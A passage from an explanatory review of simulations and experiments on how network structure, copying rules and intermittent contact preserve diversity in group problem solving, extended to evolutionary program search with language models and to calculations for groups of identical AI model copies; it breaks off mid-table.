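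No experiment has changed the possible moves, the accuracy of copying and the measure of success one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The timing of contact may also matter, since He and colleagues cite an experiment in which intermittent contact did better than constant contact. Brackbill and Centola attribute the conflicting results to experiments that relaxed parts of Lazer and Friedman's model. On that reading, groups behave as the model predicts when people must search in small steps and copy whole solutions, but can depart from the prediction when people are free to explore widely and adapt what they copy.

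## When fast sharing helps and when it hurts

Several teams have changed the rules of Lazer and Friedman's model one at a time to find out why opposite kinds of network did better in different experiments with people. In one case, changing whose solution the agents copy was enough to reverse the result.

### Copying the best or copying the majority

Barkoczi and Galesic gave 100 agents a problem with 15 yes-or-no choices and ran each simulation for 200 rounds. They used ten networks. One was a full network. In the other nine, each agent had 19 contacts, and findings travelled quickly in some of these networks and slowly in others. In each round, an agent looked at a random sample of three or nine contacts and picked out one solution by one of two rules:

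- Under the best-member rule, it picked the highest-scoring solution in the sample.
- Under the conformity rule, it picked the most common solution. If all were equally common, it picked none.

The agent adopted this solution only if it scored higher than its own, so a conformist never accepted a worse solution just because it was popular. If the solution did not score higher, the agent tried changing one random digit, as in Lazer and Friedman's model.

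On a rugged landscape (K = 7) with samples of three, best-member groups ended with better solutions in slow networks, while conformist groups did so in fast ones. Barkoczi and Galesic compared the networks by diameter, the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart. Diameter correlated with the final average score at 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under the conformity rule. Ten networks, some with the same diameter, are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but its direction clearly differs between the two rules. Conformists also did better than best-member groups in every network.

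The two rules differ most at the start. A best-member agent with a sample of three has a 75% chance of copying in the first round, because its own random solution is the best of the four only a quarter of the time. A conformist almost never copies in that round, because a sample of three different solutions has no majority, and with 32,768 possible solutions, nearly all 100 agents start with different ones.

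The difference lasts as long as a good solution is rare. Suppose a share q of an agent's contacts hold the same good solution and the rest hold worse ones, all different. A best-member agent finds the good solution if at least one of its three sampled contacts has it, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)³. A conformist needs at least two, which has probability 3q² − 2q³.

| Share of contacts with the solution | Best-member agent picks it | Conformist picks it |
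|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

Conformists search separately for a long time and start to copy in large numbers only when several agents have reached the same solution. Smaldino and colleagues compare this to a vote, in which a solution spreads after several agents have endorsed it.

This suggests why best-member groups do better in slow networks and conformists do better in fast ones. Best-member groups soon run out of different solutions, and a slow network delays that loss. Conformists keep different solutions for much longer. Even in a fully connected network, they had settled on several solutions by the end of the simulation, so their average performance depended on how far the best one had spread. A slow network delays that spread and preserves diversity that conformists would keep anyway.

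Larger samples made both rules less successful on the rugged landscape. Under the conformity rule, an agent that samples nine contacts can copy a solution that only two of them hold. If 5% of contacts hold a solution, a sample of nine is about ten times as likely as a sample of three to include at least two of them, so copying starts earlier.

Agents that never copied explored for a long time but did worse than conformists with small samples, because good solutions could not spread among them. On a landscape with a single peak, every rule led to the best solution, and the best-member rule was fastest.

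Barkoczi and Galesic also reproduced the reversal on the kind of landscape that Mason and Watts used for their oil search. They argue that the players in that search may have behaved like conformists, since players were disproportionately likely to copy a choice that two or three of their neighbours shared. That would explain why efficient networks did better there, but Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they don't know which strategies the players used.

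*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of human and AI groups by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), generalizes this result. It concludes that groups do best when either the network or the copying rule favors exploration and the other favors exploitation. The review cites Barkoczi and Galesic for this conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Copying part of a solution

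Partial copying mixes two solutions, as copying errors do. In the bakery landscape, suppose an owner opens early and sells coffee but doesn't bake on site (101, with a score of 0.43). She sees a bakery that bakes on site and sells coffee but opens late (011, with a score of 0.50). If she copies everything, her score rises to 0.50. If she copies each digit with a probability of one half, she is equally likely to end with 101, 011, 001 or 111. The last, which neither bakery had, is the best solution in the landscape, with a score of 0.80. Her expected score from partial copying is 0.55.

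Mixing can also do harm. If an owner with 110, which scores 0.40, copies half of 000, she is equally likely to end up with 100 or 010, both of which score lower.

Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone (2022), in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, tested this kind of copying on landscapes with 15 choices and every value of K from 0 to 14. In each round, an agent looked at one random contact and copied from that contact if its solution was better. The 100 agents were connected either in a ring with two neighbours each or in a full network. The simulations ran for 2,500 rounds, by which time all groups had stopped improving.

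Agents that copied half of a solution ended with better results than agents that copied all of it, in both networks and at every K above 0. Their lead grew as the landscape became more rugged. Partial copying also changed the comparison between networks:

| K | Better network with full copying | Better network with partial copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No difference at the end | No difference at the end |
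| 4 to 7 | Ring | Little difference |
| Above 10 | Ring | Full network |

With partial copying, the full network at first kept even more diversity than the ring. Two random solutions with 15 digits differ in seven or eight places on average. If they differ in eight, 254 of the 256 possible mixtures match neither original. If they differ in only one, every mixture repeats one of the originals. Partial copying therefore creates new solutions while agents differ, and makes agents converge once their solutions are similar. Agents in a full network can draw on solutions from the whole group, whereas neighbours in a ring soon have similar solutions and produce few new mixtures.

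Campbell and colleagues also asked whether the benefit came from combining useful parts or just from disturbing the solution. In a second version, agents copied some of a neighbour's digits and filled in the rest at random instead of keeping their own. At K = 6 in a full network, keeping their own digits worked better when agents copied one to four digits, but random digits worked better when they copied five to thirteen. So when agents in a full network copied about half of a solution, the benefit can't have depended on preserving good ideas of their own.

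Agents can also preserve diversity by copying whole solutions less readily. In *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, some agents copied a neighbour's solution only if it outscored their own by a certain margin. The margin can represent an inflated opinion of one's own work or the real cost of switching. On a rugged landscape, groups with larger margins found better solutions but needed more time and more experiments. On a landscape with one peak, larger margins required more time and experiments without improving the solutions.

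### Small steps and large jumps

Lazer and Friedman's caveat about radically new attempts depends on two opposite effects of step size. Larger steps leave fewer places to get stuck. In the most rugged landscape with 20 choices, every score is in effect a separate random draw, so if an agent can reach M other solutions in one step, a given solution has a 1 in M + 1 chance of being better than all of them.

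| Most digits an agent can change at once | Other solutions within reach | Solutions where it would get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 50,000 |
| 2 | 210 | about 5,000 |
| 5 | 21,699 | about 48 |

But large steps destroy more of what already works. On Lazer and Friedman's landscape, with N = 20 and K = 5, changing one digit replaces 6 of the 20 contributions on average, changing two replaces about 10, and changing five replaces about 17. A five-digit jump is therefore not much better than starting again at random, and it rarely improves a solution that is already good.

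In *Hard Work, Risk-Taking, and Diversity in a Model of Collective Problem Solving*, Boroomand and Smaldino (2021) also compared large jumps with extra single changes. According to their later paper, large jumps again helped more on complex problems, but the groups took longer to agree. Larger teams and more varied starting solutions also helped.

Large jumps help much less when a problem has one peak. If 19 of 20 digits are already right, changing one digit at random corrects the last one in 1 try out of 20. Changing five digits at random corrects it in 1 try out of 4, but also makes four right digits wrong.

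If agents search in large steps and the group can tolerate many failures, an efficient network may even work better than an inefficient one, because one agent's rare success reaches everyone at once.

### Is transient diversity a general principle?

Smaldino and colleagues argue that these results all follow from one principle, that prolonged diversity improves a group's final answer at a cost in time. They list eight ways to prolong it:

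- varied starting beliefs or solutions
- varied ways of searching
- sparse networks
- infrequent contact
- copying errors
- reluctance to copy
- selective rules for whom or what to copy
- mild distrust of other groups

They compare this idea to research on how cooperation evolves. Biologists had described kin selection, reciprocity and several other mechanisms separately before recognizing that they all bring cooperators together more often than chance would.

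Part of the principle is simple arithmetic. If one hill climber has a 5% chance of reaching the best solution from a random start, at least one of ten independent climbers will reach it 40% of the time, and at least one of sixty will reach it 95% of the time. If the group can recognize the best solution and has time to spread it, additional climbers can't make the final answer worse. Modelers usually assume the first condition and, in long runs, the second as well. When their simulations then show a benefit from prolonged diversity, that result follows partly from these assumptions. If members could not tell which solution was better, more candidates would also give them more chances to choose badly.

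The word "transient" also makes the principle hard to refute. If a group stays diverse for too long and does badly, a defender can say that its diversity was not transient. If a well-connected group does well, as in the oil search, the defender can say that something else kept its solutions diverse, which is how Smaldino and colleagues explain Mason and Watts's result. That explanation may be right, but the principle can be tested only if someone measures diversity separately from performance and states in advance how much would be enough.

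Campbell and colleagues came closer to such a test. They measured diversity throughout their simulations and found an inverted U, in which groups with a moderate amount did best. The best amount increased with K. The curves largely overlapped across the two networks and across recombination and random digits, which suggests that the amount of diversity mattered more than its source. However, they changed diversity only indirectly, through how many digits agents copied, which also affects how well good solutions survive copying. The inverted U also shows that prolonging diversity doesn't always help, even without a deadline.

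Some of the findings are not obvious from the assumptions. A full network keeps more diversity than a ring when agents copy partially, and following the majority beats following the best. These results show that diversity depends on the combination of network and behaviour, so a manager can't judge a group by its network alone.

*Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* raises a more specific objection, that groups whose members learn in different ways may succeed because the members conform only moderately, not because they differ from one another. In its simulation, which separated the two explanations, different learning strategies alone did not produce the expected benefit. *Collaboration in Social Problem-Solving* reports the opposite for its model, in which mixed populations did better than uniform ones in both efficient and inefficient networks.

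March's comparison of mixed and uniform groups doesn't show whether an organization needs members who learn at different rates or only enough members who are slow to conform. Deviant beliefs lasted longer in his mixed groups, but a uniform group whose members all learned at a rate of 0.18 would keep those beliefs as long as his half-and-half mix did.

The group that preserves diversity may not be the one that benefits from it. Smaldino and colleagues describe a model by Wu in which a dominant group of inquirers ignores evidence from a marginalized group, while the marginalized group learns from both groups. The dominant group keeps its diversity longer because it learns from less evidence. Compared with a population without this bias, the marginalized group is more likely to reach the correct belief and the dominant group is less likely to.

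Evidence from real teams is mixed. A meta-analysis by Joshi and Roh found that only differences in members' functions within the organization consistently improved performance. Other differences, such as gender, race, education or length of service, usually hurt performance or barely affected it. But the meta-analysis measured differences between people rather than between solutions, so it tests the principle only indirectly.

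### How hard a problem is hard enough

The principle is meant for problems too complex to solve by simple trial and error. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) found that the choice of network can also stop mattering when a problem becomes too hard. It compared the probability of success in a line and in a full network. At intermediate values of K, the line did better in the long run, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but its lead shrank towards zero as K approached either 0 or 19, probably because both networks succeed on very easy problems and fail on very hard ones. The simulation gave a similar curve for the travelling salesman problem, in which agents look for the shortest route through a set of cities, so the pattern is probably not limited to NK landscapes.

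Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ring kept its lead over the full network on very rugged landscapes when agents copied whole solutions. But they measured average scores, and a group can score well without finding the best solution. The value of slow sharing on very hard problems may therefore depend on whether a good solution is enough or the best one is needed.

There is a similar trade-off when groups build up many skills or inventions instead of looking for one answer. In the model from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, agents with more neighbours reached a higher average level, up to a plateau, but the group discovered far fewer different cultural traits. A community that values variety for its own sake would therefore choose a sparser network than one that wants everyone to reach a high level.

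### Conditions that change the balance

*Group problem solving* describes a trade-off between maintaining diversity and spreading good solutions, and finds that lower connectivity helps only under certain conditions. Some ways of preserving diversity work well together. In *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, for example, copying errors and reluctance to copy had roughly additive benefits. Others preserve too much diversity when combined, as many copying errors and a sparse network did.

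The table shows how each condition affects the choice between fast and slow sharing when the others are held constant. The entry for step size is partly inferred from Lazer and Friedman's caveat and the arithmetic above, while the others rest on simulations that compared networks directly. One condition can outweigh another. With partial copying, for example, even a very rugged problem can favour a full network.

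| Condition | Favours fast sharing | Favours slow sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ruggedness | One peak, which any series of improvements can reach | Several peaks, on a problem that is hard but not hopeless |
| Copying rule | Agents follow the majority of a small sample | Agents follow the best solution they see |
| Copying fidelity | Agents copy parts of solutions or make many errors | Agents copy whole solutions exactly |
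| Step size | Agents make large changes and can afford many failures | Agents make one small change at a time |
| Noise in the evidence | Results rarely mislead, so sharing them saves time | Results often mislead, and agents stop testing the option that looks worse |
| Time allowed | The deadline is early, or early results count | The deadline is late, and only the final answer counts |

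## Ways to share findings and still keep diversity

When a problem favours slow sharing, a group can still share findings freely within small subgroups and pass only a few between subgroups, or let members see each other's work only now and then. It can also store the answers its members abandon, so that someone can return to them. In March's model, turnover and mixed learning rates preserve diversity by changing who the members are or how readily they learn. The methods below instead change what members can see and when.

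### Semi-isolated subgroups

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the organizational code from March's model and let members learn from one another. They published a later version in 2010 as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*. In the 2006 version, each member has six contacts, nearly all in her own subgroup of seven, and holds beliefs about 100 dimensions of reality. In each period, she finds the majority belief on each dimension among the contacts who outperform her, and adopts each of these beliefs with probability 0.3.

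The problem is also harder than March's. The 100 dimensions form 20 blocks of five, and a block earns 5 points if all five beliefs are right and nothing otherwise. Starting beliefs are random, so a member has a 1 in 243 chance of starting with a given block right, and about 92% of members start with a score of 0.

Fang and colleagues connected the subgroups by redirecting each link, with probability β, to a random member of the organization. At β = 0.1, about one link in ten leads to a random colleague, usually in another subgroup. At β = 1, the subgroups disappear and the network is random.

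The organization had the best average performance when about 10% of the links crossed between subgroups. As β rose from 0.1 to 1, learning became faster but performance fell. Performance was also low at β = 0, where neighbouring subgroups still had a few links. When Fang and colleagues cut the subgroups off completely, the average score was close to 0 out of 100, and when they connected everyone to everyone else, it was 36.7.

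The rules suggest why both extremes fail. In an isolated subgroup of seven, there is a 56% chance that nobody starts with a complete block. Everyone in such a group scores 0, so nobody has a better colleague to learn from and the group never changes. In the fully connected organization, everyone with a score of 0 learns from the same 8% of members. Most of these members earned their points from different blocks, so their majority belief on any one dimension is little better than a guess. Nearly the whole organization begins to adopt that belief.

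Fang and colleagues measured diversity as the average share of beliefs on which two members differ. Diversity lasted longest in the nearly isolated subgroups, but these performed badly because good beliefs seldom reached anyone who could combine them with others. When 10% of links crossed between subgroups, beliefs stayed different long enough to develop and could still spread, though the organization learned more slowly than the random network. A manager wouldn't need to find the exact share of crossing links (β), because performance was relatively high over a broad range.

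Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, which developed more complex solutions than the fully connected ones, similarly used temporary subgroups. According to *Collective minds*, each group's six members worked in three pairs and swapped partners twice.

### Intermittent contact

Members can also share everything with everyone, but only at intervals. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this on the travelling salesperson problem. Participants in groups of three each looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities. They had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds and could submit a new route in each. Depending on the condition, they saw the other two members' latest routes in every round after the first, in every third round, or never.

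The groups with intermittent contact had a good chance of finding the best route, and their average route was about as good as that of groups with constant contact. In groups without contact, the average route exceeded the shortest possible length by a margin roughly 40% larger than in groups with intermittent contact. The table shows how often groups found the shortest route and how they searched.

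| | Contact every round | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which a group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes per trial | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a participant was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving a route that was already close | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Before anyone in their group had found the shortest route, participants in constant contact had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right more often than other participants did, but they seldom improved their routes from there.

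After Bernstein and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the maps and the participants' ability, the difference between constant and intermittent contact was statistically significant, but the difference between intermittent contact and no contact was not. A team that needs only one excellent answer might therefore do just as well if its members had no contact until the end. The case for intermittent contact is stronger when each member has to use their own answer.

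Even participants who already had the best route in their group improved most in the rounds when they saw the others' work after two rounds apart. They adopted legs from routes that were worse than their own overall but better in places. The others had found these legs only because they had explored by themselves.

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, less frequent copying also led to better final solutions but worse early ones. Bernstein and colleagues found no clear loss in average quality over the 17 rounds. This may be because a good route can reach everyone in a group of three in one contact round, but could take many rounds to spread through a large network. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one interval between contact rounds and expected the best interval to depend on the problem. They did not expect a benefit on very simple problems, or on problems so rugged that part of a good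 solution is useless in another.

A second set of trials let participants reload their own best route with one click. This improved average performance but reduced the number of different routes by 20% to 29%. Intermittent contact no longer had an advantage in finding the shortest route, with success rates of 39.1% for constant contact, 39.3% for intermittent contact and 38.1% for no contact. People who could always go back to their best route explored less while apart, so they had less to show each other when contact resumed.

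### Island models and takeover time

Computer scientists combine subgroups with intermittent contact in island models. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions and improves it over many rounds, called generations. An island model divides this population and works as follows:

1. The program creates several separate populations, called islands.
2. In each generation, every island selects some of its better candidates, changes or combines them, and scores the results.
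3. After a fixed number of generations, each island sends copies of some candidates to its neighbours. This is called migration.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) used six islands in a ring to search for programs that shorten the text given to a language model. Every three generations, the best 15% of each island's candidates migrated to both neighbouring islands.

How much islands slow the spread of a candidate depends on the takeover time, the number of generations a good candidate needs to fill a population through copying alone. Suppose that each place in the next generation goes to the better of two candidates picked at random. If a share x of the population consists of copies of the best candidate, the share in the next generation is on average

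1 − (1 − x)².

While the candidate is rare, its share almost doubles each generation, so it takes over a population of N in about log₂(N ln N) generations. That is about 9 generations for a population of 100 and 12 for one of 600.

In another example, 600 candidates are divided into six islands of 100, arranged in a ring. At every migration, the best 15 candidates on each island replace the worst candidates on each neighbouring island. The table gives the takeover time for the whole population under different arrangements, calculated from average shares and assuming no better candidate appears in the meantime.

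| Arrangement of 600 candidates | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| One population, everyone copies the best | 1 generation |
| One population, better of two random candidates | about 12 generations |
| Six islands, migration every 3 generations | about 12 generations |
| Six islands, migration every 20 generations | about 64 generations |

With migration every three generations, the islands preserve almost no diversity, because the candidate reaches neighbouring islands before it has taken over its own and then spreads on several at once. With migration every twenty generations, its spread is delayed at each step, and the furthest island has 60 generations to develop its own candidates before this one arrives. Division into islands therefore preserves diversity only if the time between migrations is long compared with the time a candidate needs to take over a single island. The drawback is that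 the far islands use those 60 generations to develop candidates that may be worthless.

Some systems also limit what may migrate. In *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval programs, each program can migrate only once. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies the same limit and also never lets an island's best program migrate, so that each island keeps something unique. The best program therefore can't take over other islands by migrating, although slightly worse relatives of it can still spread.

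### Archives

Subgroups, breaks and islands help a group keep its weaker answers for longer, but the answers it eventually drops are still lost. In March's model, members forget a belief when they replace it, and Lazer and Friedman's agents forget a solution when they copy a better one. If a group stores its old answers in an archive, it can return to them after it has converged.

The stored routes in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues were a kind of archive, but an archive that holds only the best answer draws people back to what they already know. MAP-Elites, a method Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, instead stores the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses one or more features of a candidate other than its score and divides their possible values into a grid. RankEvolve, for example, uses program length and how much the code differs from the rest of the population. Each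 cell holds one candidate, and a new candidate enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. The algorithm then picks candidates from different cells to improve.

An archive of this kind would help the manager who was stuck at a performance of 10 because her three activities pay off only in combination. Suppose the archive has one cell for each number of activities. Adding one activity lowers her performance to 8, but she stores the result because the cell for one activity is empty. She can later add a second activity to that version and store the result in another empty cell, even though performance falls to 7. Adding the third activity then raises it to 15. If she picks a stored version at random each time and changes one random activity, she needs 13 tries on average to reach 15.

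Testing all eight combinations would have been faster. With twenty activities, testing every combination would no longer be faster, and the archive would still let her work from versions that an ordinary search would discard. Copies of one candidate also share a single cell, so they cannot fill the archive.

The method depends on a good choice of features. Suppose the manager has only two cells, one for versions with the first activity and one for versions without it. The cells soon hold the version with no activities, which scores 10, and the version with only the first activity, which scores 8. Every version with two activities scores lower than the version already in its cell, so she can't store any of them and never reaches 15, even though her archive holds two different versions.

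Archives also take effort away from the best candidates. In a grid of 100 full cells, an algorithm that picks cells at random spends only 1% of its attempts on the best candidate.

### Program search with language models

Researchers have also combined these methods with language models to search for computer programs. The language model makes the changes that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would make at random. *EvoMaestro* (2026) distinguishes mutation, in which the model is given one program and proposes an edit, from crossover, in which it is given two or more and combines their ideas. Another program then runs and scores the result.

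FunSearch, an early example, divides its programs into islands and mixes them only within an island. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. According to Assumpção and colleagues, it was the first to show that a language model combined with evolutionary search could find solutions that surpass human baselines.

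Google DeepMind followed it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which can change entire codebases. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve balances the variety of its stored programs against their scores, using techniques such as islands and MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so other developers built open systems on the same idea, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

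Many of these systems use islands and archives together, with a separate grid for each island. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives a language-model agent on each island more control over the search by letting it write and run its own experiments before it submits a program. After each submission, the agent is shown the best program on its island and the contents of the island's grid, which has ten divisions per feature. Occasionally it is also shown the best programs from neighbouring islands. It can then borrow an idea from a neighbour's program without adopting the whole program, much as participants in the route experiment borrowed single legs.

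### What happens without islands or archives

These systems also have capable language models and make large numbers of attempts, so their success may not depend on islands or archives. Researchers can separate these causes with an ablation, removing one component and running the system again. Few published ablations remove islands or archives and report exact scores.

In the most informative comparison, Assumpção and colleagues used their system, CodeEvolve, to place 32 circles in a square without overlap while maximizing the sum of their radii. They compared islands in a ring, islands that all exchanged programs with each other, and islands without migration. Only the ring exceeded AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794. The fully connected islands scored only slightly higher on average than the islands without migration.

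Both versions of the MAP-Elites archive exceeded AlphaEvolve's score on the same problem, but a population that kept only the highest-scoring programs did not. The better version divided the feature space into irregular regions instead of a regular grid.

These results match the pattern Fang and colleagues found, in which some exchange between groups did better than either none or a great deal. But the evidence is limited. Assumpção and colleagues show the variants' scores only as curves, and the top scores are very close. Of three runs of the complete system, two beat AlphaEvolve's score by about 0.06% and one fell 0.16% short, so whether a variant beats that score depends partly on luck. Both detailed comparisons also cover only one problem and one language model.

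*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) tested ten changes to a system that writes programs to derive useful new variables from data. Replacing the islands with a single population reduced performance the most. But this change also removed the exchange between islands, and each island had specialized in certain families of programs, so the drop may reflect the loss of specialization as well as faster convergence.

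In a system that predicts vehicle air resistance, by contrast, removing the islands did less harm than making the system always pick from the top programs when choosing which to improve. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) reports that this selection rule lowered the average score to 0.7117, the lowest of the three ablations. Islands help little if the search on each one draws only on the current leaders.

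More exchange can also help. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the probability that a system would combine programs from different islands rather than the same one. On the one task it tested, performance rose steadily from a probability of 0, which resembles FunSearch, to 0.5, the highest value tried. This fits the simulations of partial copying by Campbell and colleagues, in which well-connected groups did better on very rugged problems because they could mix more varied solutions. The system also sorted the programs on each island into clusters, and it did much worse without them, so the clusters may have preserved the variety that made frequent exchange useful.

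The time and money all these methods require depend on the time and hardware needed to score a candidate. CodeEvolve's best run on the 32 circles with a small open model cost about $2 and took about two hours, so the system could make many attempts from unpromising programs. *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) says that MAP-Elites with a language model takes too many resources to be practical for large programs on graphics processors, where one test may need a lot of hardware and a long time.

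Islands and archives can preserve differences but not create them, and language models may create fewer than random changes do. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly change a program without selecting the better versions, so there was no selection pressure to converge. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variation came from replacing individual elements within the same structure. A conventional method of random change did not converge in a comparable way.

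If the same model makes the changes on every island, the islands may arrive at similar programs even without migration. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a filter that rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones. This avoids testing near-duplicates, but the model still has to generate something different.

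## What the models predict for copies of one AI model

Copies of one AI model can share every finding at once, but they may be too similar to learn much from each other. March's study and Lazer and Friedman's study both modelled groups of people, so neither covers this case, but their published rules are precise enough to work out what such a group would do. The predictions below are calculations from those rules, with invented figures where the models need them, and are not findings from either study.

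### Setting the parameters

Suppose every copy reads every result as soon as it exists and always adopts the best one. The table shows this case in the terms of the two models.

| Feature of the group | Parameter | Value for the copies |
|---|---|---|
| How readily members adopt the shared beliefs | Socialization rate, p1 | Close to 1 |
| How readily the shared beliefs follow the best-informed members | Code learning rate, p2 | High |
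| How often members look at others' solutions | Velocity | 100% |
| How often copying goes wrong | Error rate | 0% |
| How far a finding has to travel | Average path length | 1 (full network) |
| How much members differ at the start | Starting beliefs or solutions | Little or not at all |

Copies of an AI model can pass a computer program to one another without changing a character, so an error rate of 0% is realistic for programs. A copy that reads a summary of an idea and writes its own version will introduce differences, much as the oil searchers did when they chose a point near a neighbour's.

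Only the starting differences among copies depend on using a single model. Copies of several models could also share what they learn instantly, and copies of one model could work in isolation, so an experiment can separate the effect of sharing from that of a common origin.

### Identical members and the organizational code

Suppose all fifty members of March's organization start with the same beliefs, 18 of the 30 right and 12 wrong. The code starts out neutral, so every member outscores it, and on every dimension all fifty differ from it in the same way. The majority's lead k is therefore 50, and the code stays neutral on a dimension with probability

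(1 − p2)^50.

This is 0.5% at p2 = 0.1 and practically zero at p2 = 0.5. The code comes to match the members' beliefs almost at once, including the twelve false ones. After that, no member disagrees with the code and none outscores it, so nothing changes. The organization ends with 18 dimensions right whether p1 is 0.1 or 0.9, because the members never have anything to learn from the code. Slow learning can only preserve diversity that already exists, and the copies start with none.

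Turnover doesn't help either if the recruits are fresh copies of the same model with the same instructions, because they arrive with the beliefs the first members started with.

If 51 people are each right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A majority of 51 identical copies that are each right on 60% of questions is also right on only 60%, because they all give the same answers.

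Real copies differ somewhat because of random sampling. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Each copy is again right 60% of the time on average. Two copies disagree on 32% of questions, compared with 48% for two of the independent people, so the group looks fairly diverse. But its majority is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones, so it is right about 67% of the time overall. Adding more copies only makes the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer to each question.

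March's code, which learns from the better-informed copies, would do only a little better than a vote. With 20 easier questions and 10 difficult ones, even the copies that get at least 21 right each answer only about a third of the difficult ones correctly.

On each difficult question, though, about ten of the 51 copies have the right answer. A group that can test its answers, for instance by running a program or checking a proof, could find a correct one on nearly every question. Copies that differ only by chance therefore gain much more from a reliable test than from a vote.

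### Many copies on one landscape

Agents in Lazer and Friedman's model can test their solutions. In the full network, every agent's second solution is the best of 100 random ones. With N = 20, and before Lazer and Friedman skewed the scores, that best solution would score about 0.66, compared with about 0.50 for a single random solution. Copies of an AI model that all start from the same solution would not get this early gain, although a language model's first attempt may be much better than a random one.

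All the copies then experiment. If n copies each flip a random digit, the expected number of different changes that they test is

20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

Nine copies test an average of about 7.4 different changes in a round, and 100 copies test about 19.9. Only 20 changes are possible, so another 900 copies would add about 0.1 to that average. If the copies sampled identically, they would all test the same change, however many copies there were.

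A language model's proposals probably fall between these extremes, because the model is more likely to produce some ideas than others. The middle column of the table below shows the case where each copy has a 90% chance of proposing the same change and otherwise picks one of the other nineteen at random.

| Copies | Different changes tested, random choice | Different changes tested, one strong favourite | Different changes tested, identical sampling |
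|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1 |

If the copies strongly favour one change, extra copies remain useful for longer, but each one adds little. If an operator gave each copy a different digit to flip, twenty copies would test all twenty changes.

Large sharing groups are also predictable. With 100 copies that choose at random, the chance that nobody tests the best single change in a given round is 0.6%. Over ten rounds of experiments, the group has a 94% chance of finding the best single change every time. Repeated runs from the same start will then usually follow the same path to the same local optimum. Observers could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the answer is good, but it shows only that the runs followed the same path.

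Copies that don't share can take different paths from the same start. In the bakery landscape, suppose nine copies start from 010, which means baking on site but neither opening early nor selling coffee. This scores 0.30, and any single change improves it. Giving up baking on site leads to 000, which scores 0.60, but no single change from there raises the score. The other two changes score only 0.50 and 0.40 but lead on to 111, the best solution, which scores 0.80.

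Each isolated copy has a two in three chance of reaching 111, so at least one of the nine is practically certain to. If the nine share results instantly and adopt the best one, they will almost certainly get stuck at 000. If even one copy finds 000 in the first round, the others abandon better prospects to adopt it. The chance that none finds it in that round is (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%.

Other starting points favour sharing. From 101, the highest-scoring single change leads straight to 111. The next table averages over all eight possible starts.

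| Arrangement, with a common random start | Chance that someone finds the best solution |
|---|---|
| One copy alone | 69% |
| Nine copies that share after every round | 51% |
| Nine copies that compare results only at the end | 87% |

The sharing group does worse than a single copy because nine copies nearly always find the steepest step, which on this landscape is often the wrong one. The landscape is tiny and invented, so the percentages don't carry over to real problems. But they show that extra copies can reduce a group's chance of finding the best answer even when every copy works well and reports honestly.

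A common origin has a similar effect when the evidence is noisy. Zollman's doctors have random starting beliefs, so in a group of ten there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that none begins above 0.5 and the new treatment goes untested. Ten copies that all begin at 0.4 will never test it. If they all begin at 0.6, they test it with ten batches of patients per round, but they would all give up at the same moment because they share all results.

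### The best of many similar attempts

Even copies that never communicate lose something by being alike. Suppose an operator runs n copies on one problem and keeps the best result. Each result is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and any two results have a correlation of ρ. The result of copy i is then

Xᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

where Z is the part that all copies have in common, such as a blind spot in the model, and Eᵢ is the part peculiar to copy i. Both come from the same standard normal distribution. Z raises or lowers all results together and is 0 on average, so only the individual parts make the best result better than a typical one. Its expected value is

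√(1 − ρ) × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws. For 100 draws, m is 2.51. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected best result is therefore 0.71 × 2.51 = 1.77, about as good as the best of 16 independent draws.

| Copies | Correlation | Expected best result | Independent draws that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.17 | about 41 |
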